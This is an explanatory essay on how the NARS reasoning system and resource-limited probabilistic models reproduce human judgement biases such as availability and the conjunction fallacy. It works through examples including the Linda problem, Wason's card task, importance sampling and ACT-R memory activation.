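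Doves are not swimmers, so only swans and penguins count as evidence about whether swimmers are birds. Each kind of bird counts for less than one piece of evidence because the user's statements were uncertain. Two premises with a confidence of 0.8 give a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The formula then gives a confidence of 0.64/1.64 = 0.39 for one kind of bird, 1.28/2.28 = 0.56 for two, and 1.92/2.92 = 0.66 for three.

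NARS reached these answers by drawing a separate conclusion from each kind of bird and merging the conclusions as it went along. It can therefore report an answer at any stage, as it did at step 83. A person could describe the answers as statistics ("two of three kinds of bird swim"), but NARS did not list the birds and count the swimmers.

In this run, NARS answered early but without bias. Swans and penguins both support the claim that swimmers are birds, so the frequency was 1 whether NARS had used one or both. The evidence on whether birds are swimmers was mixed, but NARS had already used all of it when it first replied. If it had replied after using only the doves, the frequency would have been 0, and after only the swans it would have been 1. Wang notes that NARS is not guaranteed to use all the relevant evidence and that in more complex cases it typically doesn't.

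The evidence in this run was already in memory when the user asked. In another run, the answer changed because new information arrived. The user first told NARS that sports are physical activities and that chess mostly isn't one, and NARS gave the statement "chess is a sport" a frequency of 0.20. After the user added that sports and chess are both competitions, the frequency rose to 0.60. An early answer from NARS can be wrong because NARS has not yet received the relevant evidence or has not yet retrieved it from memory.

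### An illustration with unequal priorities

A made-up example shows how retrieval can bias an answer. Suppose NARS has beliefs about ten kinds of bird, four of which swim and six of which don't, and a user asks whether birds swim. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each kind count as one full piece of evidence, and let k be 1. The four positive pieces each have a priority of 0.9, and the six negative pieces each have a priority of 0.2.

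Unequal priorities like these could arise if users had often asked NARS for an example of a swimmer. NARS answers such questions with the statement that has the highest expectation. If both statements have a confidence of 0.8, "swans are swimmers" has an expectation of 0.9, while "doves are swimmers", which has a frequency of 0, has an expectation of 0.1. Beliefs about birds that swim would keep gaining priority because they provide good answers, while the priority of beliefs about other birds would decay.

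The priorities of the positive pieces add up to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and those of the negative pieces to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. The first piece that NARS draws is therefore positive with probability 3.6/4.8, or 0.75, although only 40% of the evidence is positive.

Now suppose it answers after three draws, two positive and one negative:

| Evidence used | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
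| Two positive, one negative | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| All ten pieces | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The early answer would lead NARS to bet that a bird swims, and the full evidence would lead it to bet the other way.

These priorities make NARS likely to overestimate the frequency if it stops after three pieces of evidence. If it uses each piece only once and the priorities stay the same, at least two of the first three pieces will be positive 83% of the time, compared with 33% if the priorities were equal. Over many such searches, the frequency after three pieces would average 0.71 with the unequal priorities and 0.40, the correct value, with equal ones. Stopping early adds only random error when the priorities are equal, but it produces a bias when the search favours one kind of evidence.

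The confidence value does not reveal a skewed selection of evidence, because its formula includes only the amount. Any three full pieces of evidence give a confidence of 0.75, however NARS selected them. Revision does not correct the skew either. A polling company that had reached too many pensioners would give each of them less weight, but NARS adds up its evidence without allowing for how likely it was to retrieve each piece. A user would be mistaken to read 0.75 as the chance that the answer is right.

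More time would help in this example, since the frequency would fall to 0.40 once NARS had used all ten pieces. But forgetting could make the error permanent. If the bag had room for only six pieces, NARS would delete four of the negative ones, and the frequency would be 0.67 even after it had used all six. The deleted evidence would still count only if NARS had already merged it into a stored conclusion.

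### How far the likeness to people goes

Most steps in Tversky and Kahneman's account of availability have a counterpart in NARS.

| In people | In NARS |
|---|---|
| They search memory for instances | It draws beliefs at random, favouring those with high priority |
| Recent events come to mind easily | A new belief starts with the highest priority, which then decays |
| Repetition strengthens a memory | Use can raise a belief's priority and makes it fade more slowly |
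| One idea calls up associated ones | A task can only combine with a belief that shares a term with it |
| They judge from the instances they have found | It reports the best answer it has found so far |

The clearest difference from human availability is the role of ease of recall. The formulas for frequency and confidence in NARS do not depend on how long a search took or how many attempts failed. Unlike the women in Schwarz and colleagues' experiment, NARS should therefore give a higher estimate after finding twelve examples than after finding six. With k = 1 and no negative evidence, the expectation is 0.93 after six positive pieces of evidence and 0.96 after twelve. NARS shows availability in the sense that easily retrieved cases dominate its answers, but its estimates depend on the content of those cases, and it has no equivalent of the feeling that an example came easily.

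Fame and drama also work differently in NARS than in people. A person may remember a plane crash because it was frightening. In the 1995 version of NARS, a belief stands out only because a user gave the input a high priority or durability, or because of how NARS has used the belief since.

Once NARS has merged its evidence about birds and swimming, it stores the result as a belief with its own frequency and confidence, and it can answer later questions from that belief without searching for instances. This resembles the rough record of letter frequencies that Sedlmeier and colleagues think people keep as they read. NARS uses whichever it retrieves first, individual cases or the stored belief, and that belief may have come from a skewed search.

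NARS has no separate procedure for judging by availability, so some psychologists would hesitate to call any of this a heuristic, though the label makes no difference to the effect on its answers. Herman (2022) argues in *What our Explanatory Expectations of Cognitive Heuristics Should Be* that cognitive psychologists are mistaken to presume that each heuristic corresponds to a distinct mechanism. On this view, the lack of a dedicated mechanism would not disqualify NARS.

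It is less clear that the norms behind NARS make availability unavoidable. A system that cannot use all its evidence in time has to select some of it, but it doesn't have to prefer what is recent or has been useful. It could draw relevant beliefs with equal probability, which would make its early answers noisy but unbiased. However, it would waste steps on beliefs that seldom help answer a question, such as the belief that a dog is a thing. Wang's priorities serve to find more useful beliefs, but they also determine the sample from which NARS estimates frequencies, and useful beliefs can be unrepresentative.

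Wang also justifies the priority rules less strongly than the evidence measures. The rule for revision follows from the definition of evidence, but in the dissertation Wang describes the functions that set priorities as "by no means optimal" and subject to change. These functions are reasonable, but others would also be compatible with a finite, open system that works in real time. NARS therefore shows that a system designed from norms can display availability, but not that every such system must.

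The tests in the dissertation cannot show whether the time saved is worth the bias. They involved fewer than 20 concepts, and Wang acknowledged that a program that simply counted the evidence would do better on the questions in the published examples. The argument for selecting by priority applies to memories so large that counting all the evidence would take too long.

### Later work on NARS

Wang returned to the comparison with human judgement in a 1996 article, *Heuristics and normative models of judgement under uncertainty*. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* describes it in one line as being about how NARS can reproduce various "heuristics and biases" observed in human reasoning. In *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition*, Kilic and Wang (2015) explain the likeness by arguing that the human mind evolved under the same shortage of knowledge and resources that NARS was designed for. They apply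 NARS to several classic results, including the Linda problem and a reasoning task with cards.

A second edition of Wang's book on the logic of NARS appeared in 2025, and Wang's overview from January of that year lists the control mechanism and the input and output channels as the current focus of development. The rules for which evidence NARS retrieves are therefore still changing, and the exact behaviour of the 1995 program may not carry over to later versions such as OpenNARS, an open-source implementation.

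The definitions of frequency and confidence have changed less. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, gives the same formulas as the dissertation, with k still usually set to 1. But some rules of inference have changed. The 1995 formula for the frequency of a conclusion deduced from two premises was f1f2/(f1 + f2 − f1f2), while Xu gives the standard formula as f1f2. If both premises have a frequency of 0.5, the old rule gives 0.33 and the new one 0.25.

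Xu also describes a flaw in how people working on NARS have often represented avoidance. By convention, they expressed avoiding pain as a goal of bringing about "no pain". Suppose pressing a button is usually followed by no pain (frequency 0.9), but is often followed by pain when a light is on (0.7). NARS can conclude that it should press the button to achieve "no pain", and because 0.9 is greater than 0.7, it may do so even when the light is on. Xu's solution is to represent things to avoid separately from things to pursue.

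This error has a different source from availability. In the bird example, NARS would correct its answer if it had time to use the rest of its evidence, but under the old convention for avoidance, it could use every relevant belief and still press the button.

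## Whether departing from probability theory is always an error

NARS gives unorthodox answers to two famous reasoning problems, mainly because it counts things as evidence that the usual standards leave out. Wang and several co-authors attribute this disagreement to flaws in the standards.

### The Linda problem

In a study Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people ranked statements about a woman named Linda by probability. Linda is described as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. One statement was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Abdel-Fattah and colleagues report that 85% ranked the second statement above the first.

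This is the conjunction fallacy, which means judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone. One line proves that it breaks the rules of probability:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) ≥ P(A and B)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first, whatever the description says.

NARS can reach the same ranking as most people because of how it defines meaning. *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) gives each term an extension (its known special cases) and an intension (the more general terms that apply to it). Ravens belong to the extension of "bird", and "animal" belongs to its intension. NARS uses both as evidence, so its rating of "Linda is a bank teller" depends partly on how well she matches the properties it associates with bank tellers.

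Suppose NARS associates four properties with bank tellers, and believes that Linda has one of them and lacks the other three. It associates another four with feminists, and believes that she has them all. If a feminist bank teller has all eight properties, each property counts as one piece of evidence and k is 1, the results are:

| Statement about Linda | Properties she has | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
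|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Feminist bank teller | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Adding a condition to a description can only reduce the number of people who meet it. But it also adds properties to compare with Linda's, and she has all the new ones, so the match improves.

Abdel-Fattah and colleagues say that this ranking looks like a fallacy only if one applies probability theory to instances, so that base rates matter and properties do not. But probability theory can also take properties into account, through Bayes' theorem, its rule for using evidence. Linda's properties can raise or lower the probability that she is a bank teller, but they cannot make the conjunction more probable than either of its parts.

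### Wason's card-selection task

In the psychologist Peter Wason's task, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

In classical logic the answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would make the rule false. The K card has no D, and the 3 card cannot break the rule whatever is on its back. Most people turn over the D, many also choose the 3, and few choose the 7. Wang (2021) notes in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* that psychologists have widely used classical logic as the standard here and treated other answers as fallacies.

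In NARS, the truth value of the rule depends on both positive and negative evidence. A D behind the 3 would be positive evidence and a D behind the 7 would be negative evidence, so every card except the K is worth turning over by NARS's standard. To explain why people leave out the 7, Abdel-Fattah and colleagues add that a system with limited resources may not recognise all the relevant evidence, and that the 7 is the hardest to recognise.

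The common answer is therefore incomplete even by NARS's standard. Suppose the D card has a 3 on its back, and the 3 and 7 cards both have a D. Someone who turns over only the D and the 3 will find two positive cases and a frequency of 1. Turning over the 7 as well would lower the frequency to 0.67 and show that the rule is false in the classical sense. The appeal to limited resources also needs independent support, since there are only four cards to consider.

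People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21 and they must choose among a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Abdel-Fattah and colleagues take this as a sign that the card version causes a misunderstanding, because psychologists expect participants to reason from fixed truths while participants reason as they do in everyday life. Stenning and van Lambalgen also connect the results to how people understand the conditional rule, and illustrate their analysis with tutorial dialogues.

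Kilic and Wang state that traditional normative models cannot explain the results on either problem. This is too strong for the cards. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarises 16 theories of the task, some of which use probabilities, and probability theory also gives a reason to turn over the 3. Suppose the cards come from a large pack in which 10% have a D and 10% have a 3, and someone thinks it equally likely that the Ds and 3s are always on the same cards or that letters and numbers are paired at random. Turning over a 3 would rule out the first possibility 45% of the time, compared with 5% for a 7. This reasoning applies if the person takes the rule to be about the whole pack, although the task as set concerns only four cards.

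### The claim that the standards are at fault

Abdel-Fattah and colleagues conclude that many heuristics, biases and even fallacies follow from a normative model with more realistic assumptions. They think the two problems mainly show the limits of classical logic and probability theory. Wang went further in *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), arguing that minor repairs to the traditional models will not produce one that works when knowledge and resources are insufficient.

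The two problems do not support this claim in the same way. Leaving out the 7 could result from limited resources, and a system with more time might find that card. In the Linda example, NARS has already used all eight properties, and its ranking comes from its definition of evidence. Limited knowledge is a good reason to use properties, since a reasoner often knows what bank tellers are like without knowing many of them. But a system could use properties and still never rate a conjunction above either of its parts.

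Reproducing the human answer is also weak support for any one norm. Abdel-Fattah and colleagues sketch a similar explanation of the Linda ranking using Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection, a program that finds analogies from shared structure. It works quite differently from NARS, but they expect it to favour the same description because that description fits Linda's profile more coherently.

### Wang's argument about revising beliefs

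Wang has another objection to using probability theory as the standard. In *The limitation of Bayesianism*, Wang (2004) argues that one probability for each belief is not enough for a system that has to revise its beliefs. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang, 1993) gives the detailed argument against systems that represent their knowledge as a single probability distribution and learn by conditioning. When such a system learns that E is true, the new probability of every statement becomes its old probability given E.

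A system can condition on new information only if the information is a definite statement, not a statistic or an estimate, and the system has already assigned it a nonzero probability. The background knowledge used to set the initial probabilities does not have to meet these requirements. For example, a designer who knows that about 90% of doves fly can allow for this when setting up the system, but if the same statistic arrives later, the system may have no way to condition on it.

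A more flexible method, Jeffrey's rule, accepts uncertain evidence. If new information indicates that the probability of A should be m, every other statement x gets the probability

P_new(x) = P(x given A) × m + P(x given not A) × (1 − m)

But the new value m replaces the old probability of A. Suppose a system gives A a probability of 0.9 because A held in 900 of 1,000 cases, and A held in two of the five cases in a new report. If the system takes m from the report, the probability drops to 0.4. NARS would pool the cases and get a frequency of 902/1,005, which is still about 0.90.

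Wang argues the problem is that a probability of 0.9 does not show how much evidence it is based on. Likewise, a probability of 0.5 may reflect complete ignorance or a great deal of evenly balanced evidence. A rule that uses only the probabilities therefore has no basis for deciding how much weight to give the old evidence.

### Bayesian replies

One reply is to store more than a single probability. For the crows, a Bayesian can keep a distribution over all the possible proportions of black crows. The usual choice, a beta distribution, needs only two counts, one for black crows and one for the rest. If both counts start at k/2, the probability that the next crow is black is

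(w+ + k/2) / (w + k)

This equals the expectation that NARS calculates from frequency and confidence. After one black crow, with k = 1, both methods give 0.75. New reports add to the counts, so a thousand old cases would outweigh five new ones.

The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman made a related suggestion, to use the standard deviation to measure how far expectations might change. Wang rejected it because, if every test gives the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero however many tests there were. That is true of the results, but the standard deviation of the beta distribution does depend on the amount of evidence, falling from 0.25 after one black crow to 0.007 after a hundred.

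This reply assumes that the model included crows and their colours from the start, so Wang's point about unforeseen information still stands. A Bayesian might answer that some larger model would have allowed for that information. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, shows that a shift from old probabilities to a set of possible new ones can be represented as conditioning if and only if the old and new probabilities satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. Roughly, this principle requires today's probability to be an average of the probabilities one might hold tomorrow. For example, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 might move to 0.9 or 0.3, since a one-third chance of 0.9 and a two-thirds chance of 0.3 average 0.5. If the only possible moves were to 0.9 and 0.7, no average of them could equal 0.5.

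Many more changes of belief can therefore count as Bayesian than Wang's requirements suggest. But knowing that a suitable model exists does not help a system find one before it has to answer. Philosophers are also still working on the rule of conditioning. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) argues that conditioning is too rigid when learning that something is true also changes one's view of how it came to be true, and proposes a generalisation in the style of Jeffrey's rule. Wang was right that conditioning alone is not a general method of revision, but this does not show that probability theory cannot represent the amount of evidence.

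None of this justifies the Linda ranking, because that ranking compares two statements at the same time and on the same evidence, and so does not depend on any rule for revising beliefs.

### NARS compared with Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel and colleagues designed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) to keep some features of NARS within a framework compatible with probability theory. PLN gives each statement a strength and a confidence, much like the two numbers in NARS. It also gives each term a probability, the base rate of that kind of thing in the relevant context. NARS has no simple counterpart to these base rates.

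*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) compares the two systems when base rates are very uncertain. The table gives strength (or frequency) multiplied by confidence for one example of each type of inference. Deduction follows a chain from A to B to C, induction relates two terms through a shared instance, and abduction relates them through a shared property.

| Inference | PLN | NARS |
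|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 |

The agreement between PLN and NARS is less impressive than it looks. Goertzel set k to 0.5, and with the more usual value of 1 the NARS figure for induction would be 0.201. The deduction formula comes from the 1995 version of NARS, and later versions have changed it. For deduction, the two systems also reach the same product from different factors, 0.42 × 0.72 in PLN and 0.48 × 0.63 in NARS. NARS does not use this product to choose bets. It uses Wang's expectation formula, which would give 0.44 for PLN's numbers and 0.49 for those of NARS.

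Goertzel finds that when base rates are well known, individual inferences in PLN and NARS generally give extremely different results, because PLN then relies heavily on Bayes' theorem. Lack of knowledge is therefore a better defence of NARS's departure from probability theory when base rates are unknown. A system that has reliable base rates needs some other defence if its rules don't use them.

### A bet on Linda's occupation

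A system that departs from probability theory may have answered a different question well, answered the question it was asked as well as its resources allowed, or made an error. More than one of these can be true at once.

The first description fits many answers to the Linda problem. People may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible given what we know about her", and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. The NARS ranking is also sensible if the question is which description fits her better.

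A bet removes the ambiguity. Suppose one ticket pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller, and another pays $10 if she is a bank teller and a feminist. The first ticket pays whenever the second does, and also pays if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Someone who pays 10 cents to exchange the first ticket for the second will therefore be at least 10 cents worse off, whatever is true of Linda. NARS uses expectation when it has to bet, and in the example above its expectation was 0.61 for the conjunction and 0.30 for "bank teller". It would prefer the second ticket, so using its good answer about resemblance to place this bet would be a mistake.

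The choice can be wrong even if the method behind it was the best available. Suppose a player has 200 seconds to pick the better ticket in each of 100 pairs, with each pair about a different stranger. Judging by resemblance takes two seconds per pair and is right 90% of the time, so the player gets about 90 pairs right. A full calculation is always right but takes 20 seconds per pair, so the player finishes only ten pairs and, by guessing the other 90, gets about 55 right. Resemblance is the better method for this game, even though it picks the wrong ticket for Linda.

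In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy similarly distinguishes epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe given the evidence, from instrumental rationality, which concerns how to achieve one's goals. Making the best use of limited resources is instrumentally rational, so in Levy's view it does not show whether the resulting beliefs are epistemically rational.

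Levy's example is an experiment on how people predict the movement of objects. People judged it more probable that a tower of bricks would collapse with the red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than that it would collapse at all. Other researchers suggested that people do this because they mentally simulate only part of the scene, which saves effort. Levy accepts that this explanation may be right, but insists that the conjunction fallacy is still a fallacy. Levy also objects to calling such reasoning "approximately" Bayesian, because good approximations normally come close to the right answer and these shortcuts often do not.

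### Making "rational given its limits" testable

Almost any mistake can look rational if one decides what the system's limits are after seeing the mistake. To make the claim that a mistake is rational testable, its defenders have to state in advance the system's goal, its resources and the methods it could use, and then show that none of the other methods would do better. They should also predict which errors will disappear when the resources increase.

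The ticket game allows such a prediction. Suppose players can also check whether one ticket pays in every case in which the other does. The check adds half a second per pair and would correct four of the ten errors players make when they judge by resemblance. With 200 seconds, a player who always checks can judge only 80 pairs and gets about 85 right after guessing the rest, while a player who skips the check gets 90 right. With 250 seconds, a player can check every pair and get 94 right. Players who are doing the best they can should therefore stop choosing the wrong Linda ticket when they have 250 seconds. If they still choose it, lack of time does not explain the error.

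Kahneman and Tversky's health-survey problem already provides some evidence of this kind about people. Far fewer people made the conjunction error when they estimated numbers of men instead of percentages. The new wording gave them no extra information about the men, so many of those who made the error with percentages could evidently have avoided it using what they already knew. The new wording may, however, have made the right method easier to find.

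A test of NARS would have to fix k and the rules for setting priorities beforehand, since Wang allows both to vary. Researchers could then run NARS and a copy that never rates a conjunction above either of its parts on the same large set of bets, with different amounts of time and memory. If the copy lost fewer bets with the same resources, the original's Linda answer would not be the best that a system with those limits could do. If applying the extra rule took so much time that the copy did worse overall, the result would support the claim of relative rationality, though each preference for the conjunction would still be an error.

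## Why limited computation favours memorable and extreme cases

NARS departs from probability theory by design, but a system that fully accepts probability theory can also judge by what is easiest to retrieve. Exact probabilities often take too long to calculate, so the system has to work from a limited number of cases, and there can be good reasons to choose atypical ones.

### Why exact inference is hard

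AI researchers often represent uncertain knowledge as a belief network, also called a Bayesian network. Arrows run from each variable to those that directly depend on it, for example from a disease to its symptoms. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Inference means calculating the probabilities of some variables from observed values of others, such as the probability of a disease given a patient's symptoms.

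The obvious way to calculate an exact probability is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit the observations, but 40 yes-or-no variables have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Faster methods exist for some simple structures, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. A method that was fast for every network could therefore be used to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

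Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that belief networks can encode the puzzle of whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. In the network, each variable is true with probability 0.5, and a final variable is true if and only if the others meet all the conditions. The final variable's probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If a puzzle with 40 variables has one solution, that probability is about one in 1.1 trillion, and exact inference has to distinguish it from zero.

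Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that good approximations are also hard to guarantee. An estimate within a factor of two of the truth would be zero if the puzzle had no solution and positive if it had one, so computing it would solve the puzzle too. Guaranteeing an answer to within a few percentage points is also hard, because observations can be rare. With no observations to match, a computer can simulate 1,000 random patients and usually estimate how common a disease is to within about three percentage points. But if the patient's combination of symptoms occurs in one person in a million, the computer must simulate about a million patients, on average, to find a match.

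These results concern the worst cases. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that approximation is hard for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They also found an efficient method for networks in which no variable's probabilities vary too much with the values of the variables that point to it. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from relationships that are nearly certain.

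### Including the cost of reasoning

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposed treating computation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. The value of running a program is then the value of the decision it leads to, minus the value lost to delay and other drawbacks.

Suppose a medical program's advice would be worth 80 points after one minute of computation, 90 after two and 94 after three. If each minute of delay lowers that value by 6 points, the net values are 74, 78 and 76, so the program should stop after two minutes. If each minute lowers it by only 1 point, the net values are 79, 88 and 91, and the program should continue for at least three. An approximate answer can therefore be the better choice even when the program could calculate a more accurate one. Horvitz wrote that limited resources can lead the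 strictest formalists to admire heuristics.

Unlike Wang, Horvitz kept probability theory and utility theory as the standard and used them to choose between approximations as well. The difficulty is that deciding how long to think also takes time. Horvitz therefore wanted control strategies that were cheap to apply, including some that designers could work out in advance. (Training a neural network goes further in this direction, since most of the computation takes place before anyone asks a question.)

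### Importance sampling

If a program can examine only a few cases, typical cases are not always the best choice. Suppose a delivery company wants to know the average cost of a trip. Ninety-nine trips in 100 cost $1 each, and one ends in a breakdown that costs $100. The average is 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99.

A program that simulates ten typical trips will see no breakdown about 90% of the time, and will then estimate the average at $1. If it sees one breakdown, its estimate will be $10.90. These estimates are right on average, but each is far from the true average of $1.99.

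Importance sampling draws cases from a more convenient distribution, q, and corrects for the difference. Each case gets the weight w = p/q, where p is its true probability and q is the probability of drawing it. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = sum of (w × value) / sum of w

Suppose the program draws breakdowns half the time. A breakdown gets the weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary trip gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If five of the ten simulated trips are breakdowns, the estimate is $1.99. There are between three and seven breakdowns 89% of the time, and the estimate is then between $1.43 and $3.28. Drawing breakdowns half the time gives a much better estimate from the same number of trips.

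### Spending a few samples on extreme outcomes

In psychology, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, proposed that people do something similar when they make decisions. In their model, utility-weighted sampling, a person imagines a few possible outcomes of an action and estimates from them how good or bad the action would be on average. The distribution that makes this estimate vary least is

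q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − E[u]|

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o, u(o) is its utility (how much better or worse it is than not acting), E[u] is the average utility of the action, and ∝ means "is proportional to". An outcome should therefore come to mind more often when it is more probable and when its utility is further from the average.

There is an obvious problem with this formula, which is that E[u] is the number the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest using the average from similar past decisions instead, or zero if there is nothing to go on. With zero, the formula becomes

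q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o)|

For the delivery company, a breakdown gets 0.01 × 100 = 1 and an ordinary trip gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Breakdowns therefore make up 1/1.99, or about half, of the imagined trips. (The exact formula gives precisely half.)

The weights still correct the estimate of average cost. But someone who judged how common breakdowns are by counting them among the imagined trips would put them at 50% instead of 1%.

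In Lieder and colleagues' model, people also apply the weights when they estimate frequencies, instead of making this raw count. They still overestimate extreme events because they imagine so few cases. The table shows the error that would remain for breakdowns, whose true frequency is 1%.

| Trips imagined | Average raw share of breakdowns | Average weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
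| 2 | 50% | 26% |
| 4 | 50% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.4% |

With two imagined trips, the average is high because both are breakdowns a quarter of the time. The weights cannot correct a sample that contains only one kind of case. More computation removes this bias when the cases are weighted, but not when someone relies on the raw count.

Nobandegani, Campoli and Shultz (2018), in *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo*, formally define availability bias as the unweighted version, p × |u|. They prove that it can lead to the conjunction fallacy if "A and B" is much more extreme than A or B alone. For example, an earthquake that causes a deadly flood might be a tenth as probable as an earthquake but 50 times as bad, so its subjective probability would be five times that of an earthquake. The proof treats the two events as separate items, each with its own utility. A program that simulated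 complete cases and counted them would not make this error, because every earthquake with a flood would also count as an earthquake.

The case for utility-weighted sampling is strongest when a rare outcome should settle the decision. Lieder and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, with a utility of 1 for surviving and minus one billion for dying. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need 51 of them to be at least 99.99% sure of declining to play, but with utility-weighted sampling, one is enough. If a disaster had a probability of one in a million, someone sampling by probability would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of including it.

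But the advantage depends on the stakes. Suppose this disaster also has a utility of minus one billion, but the ordinary outcome is worth 5,000. The action's average utility is about 4,000, so it is worth taking. Someone who imagined one outcome by utility-weighted sampling would think of the disaster one time in six and refuse, while someone who imagined a typical outcome would almost always accept. The mathematical argument is also weakest for very small samples. Lieder and colleagues choose the distribution that minimises random variation, on the grounds that variation outweighs bias as the number of samples grows, but they apply the result to people who may imagine only one or two outcomes.

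A person also needs a way to favour extreme outcomes without first evaluating them all. Lieder and colleagues suggest that memory does this when it stores experiences, by giving each one a strength proportional to how far its utility was from what the person expected. If a gambler has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once, and strength equals the amount won or lost, the losses have a total strength of 1,345 and the win has a strength of 1,000. The win will then come to mind first 43% of the time, even though no rule favours big wins during recall. Priority in NARS also makes some items easier to retrieve, but it rises with usefulness rather than the size of the stakes.

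### Testing the model on people

Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. They paid a bonus for accuracy and excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. People tended to overestimate the frequency of more extreme events by a larger amount, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across events. Across individual judgements, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.14.

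The average estimate for murder was about 160 times the true figure, and for suicide about ten times. People's estimates of how many adults had moved home were 52% too low. Lichtenstein's students, by contrast, put homicide at less than half its true number. Part of the difference may be that Lichtenstein and colleagues used geometric means, which are much less sensitive to a few enormous guesses.

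This experiment could not separate extremity from rarity, because the extreme events were mostly rare (the correlation was −0.67). Compression alone could therefore produce the same pattern, so Lieder and colleagues turned to experiments that Christopher Madan and colleagues had published in 2014, in which extreme and moderate outcomes were equally common. Participants repeatedly chose between doors that gave or took away points. One door gave either 40 points or nothing, with equal probability, and another took away either 40 points or nothing. Afterwards, people tended to recall the extreme outcomes first and to overestimate how often they had occurred, which rarity cannot explain.

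The model reproduced the direction of these results but often exaggerated their size. It predicted that people would estimate the frequency of the 40-point gain at 83% and the 40-point loss at 87.5%, when both were 50%. A later version, in which memories build up through learning, came closer to the results.

The model also offers an explanation of the Allais paradox. One choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain money. Another choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and most people take the 33% chance of $2,500. The first choice only adds a 66% chance of $2,400 to both options of the second, which should make no difference according to expected utility theory. In the model, the 1% chance of nothing makes up 42% of the imagined outcomes in the first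 choice, which makes the gamble look worse. However, the model predicts only a tiny reversal, taking the certain money 56% of the time and the 33% chance of $2,500 50.4% of the time.

Lieder and colleagues also tested utility-weighted sampling on 60 choices between gambles from a research competition, after fitting the model to a separate set. Its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for a standard version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice. The best model had an error of 0.012. Utility-weighted sampling predicts these choices reasonably well, but its main attraction is that the same principle also applies to memory and judgements of frequency.

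### Memory as a forecast of what will be needed

Much of what comes easily to mind is recent or familiar, not extreme. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) argued that this too could be a sensible response to limits. No system can keep a huge store of memories equally accessible, so the best it can do is give the easiest access to those it is most likely to need. A search should consider memories in order of this "need probability", p, and stop when the effort of considering another exceeds p × G, where G is the gain from a successful retrieval.

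Anderson and Schooler studied how the need for a memory depends on its past use, using three records of demands on memory: two years of *New York Times* headlines, speech to children, and Anderson's incoming email. For example, a name in a headline requires readers to remember who the person is. For each word, Anderson and Schooler counted the days it had appeared in the previous 100 and checked whether it appeared the next day. The chance was almost exactly proportional to that count, so a word that had appeared on 20 of the 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day.

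The odds of a word appearing also fell with the time since its last appearance. They followed a power function, in which every tenfold increase in the delay divides the odds by the same number. In the headlines, the odds for a word last seen ten days ago were about a fifth of those for a word last seen one day ago. Email and speech to children gave similar curves. Human forgetting has the same general shape, fast at first and then slower, although the rates differ.

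Anderson and Schooler concluded that memory has this form because the environment does, but acknowledged that the match could be a coincidence. Memory could also have shaped the three records, since people produced all of them and may write and talk about what they remember most easily.

ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that Anderson developed, turns this idea into a formula for how accessible a memory is, known as its base-level activation:

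B = ln(sum of t^−d)

Here t is the time since each past use of the memory, and d sets how quickly the effect of a use fades. Suppose d is 0.5 and time is in days. An item seen once, yesterday, has an activation of ln(1) = 0. An item seen three times, all 100 days ago, has an activation of ln(3 × 100^−0.5) = ln(0.3), or about −1.2. The item seen yesterday is more accessible, even though the other was seen three times.

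If neither item appears again, the older one overtakes the newer one after 12 more days, because its three uses are now fading more slowly. With exponential forgetting at a single rate, their order would never change.

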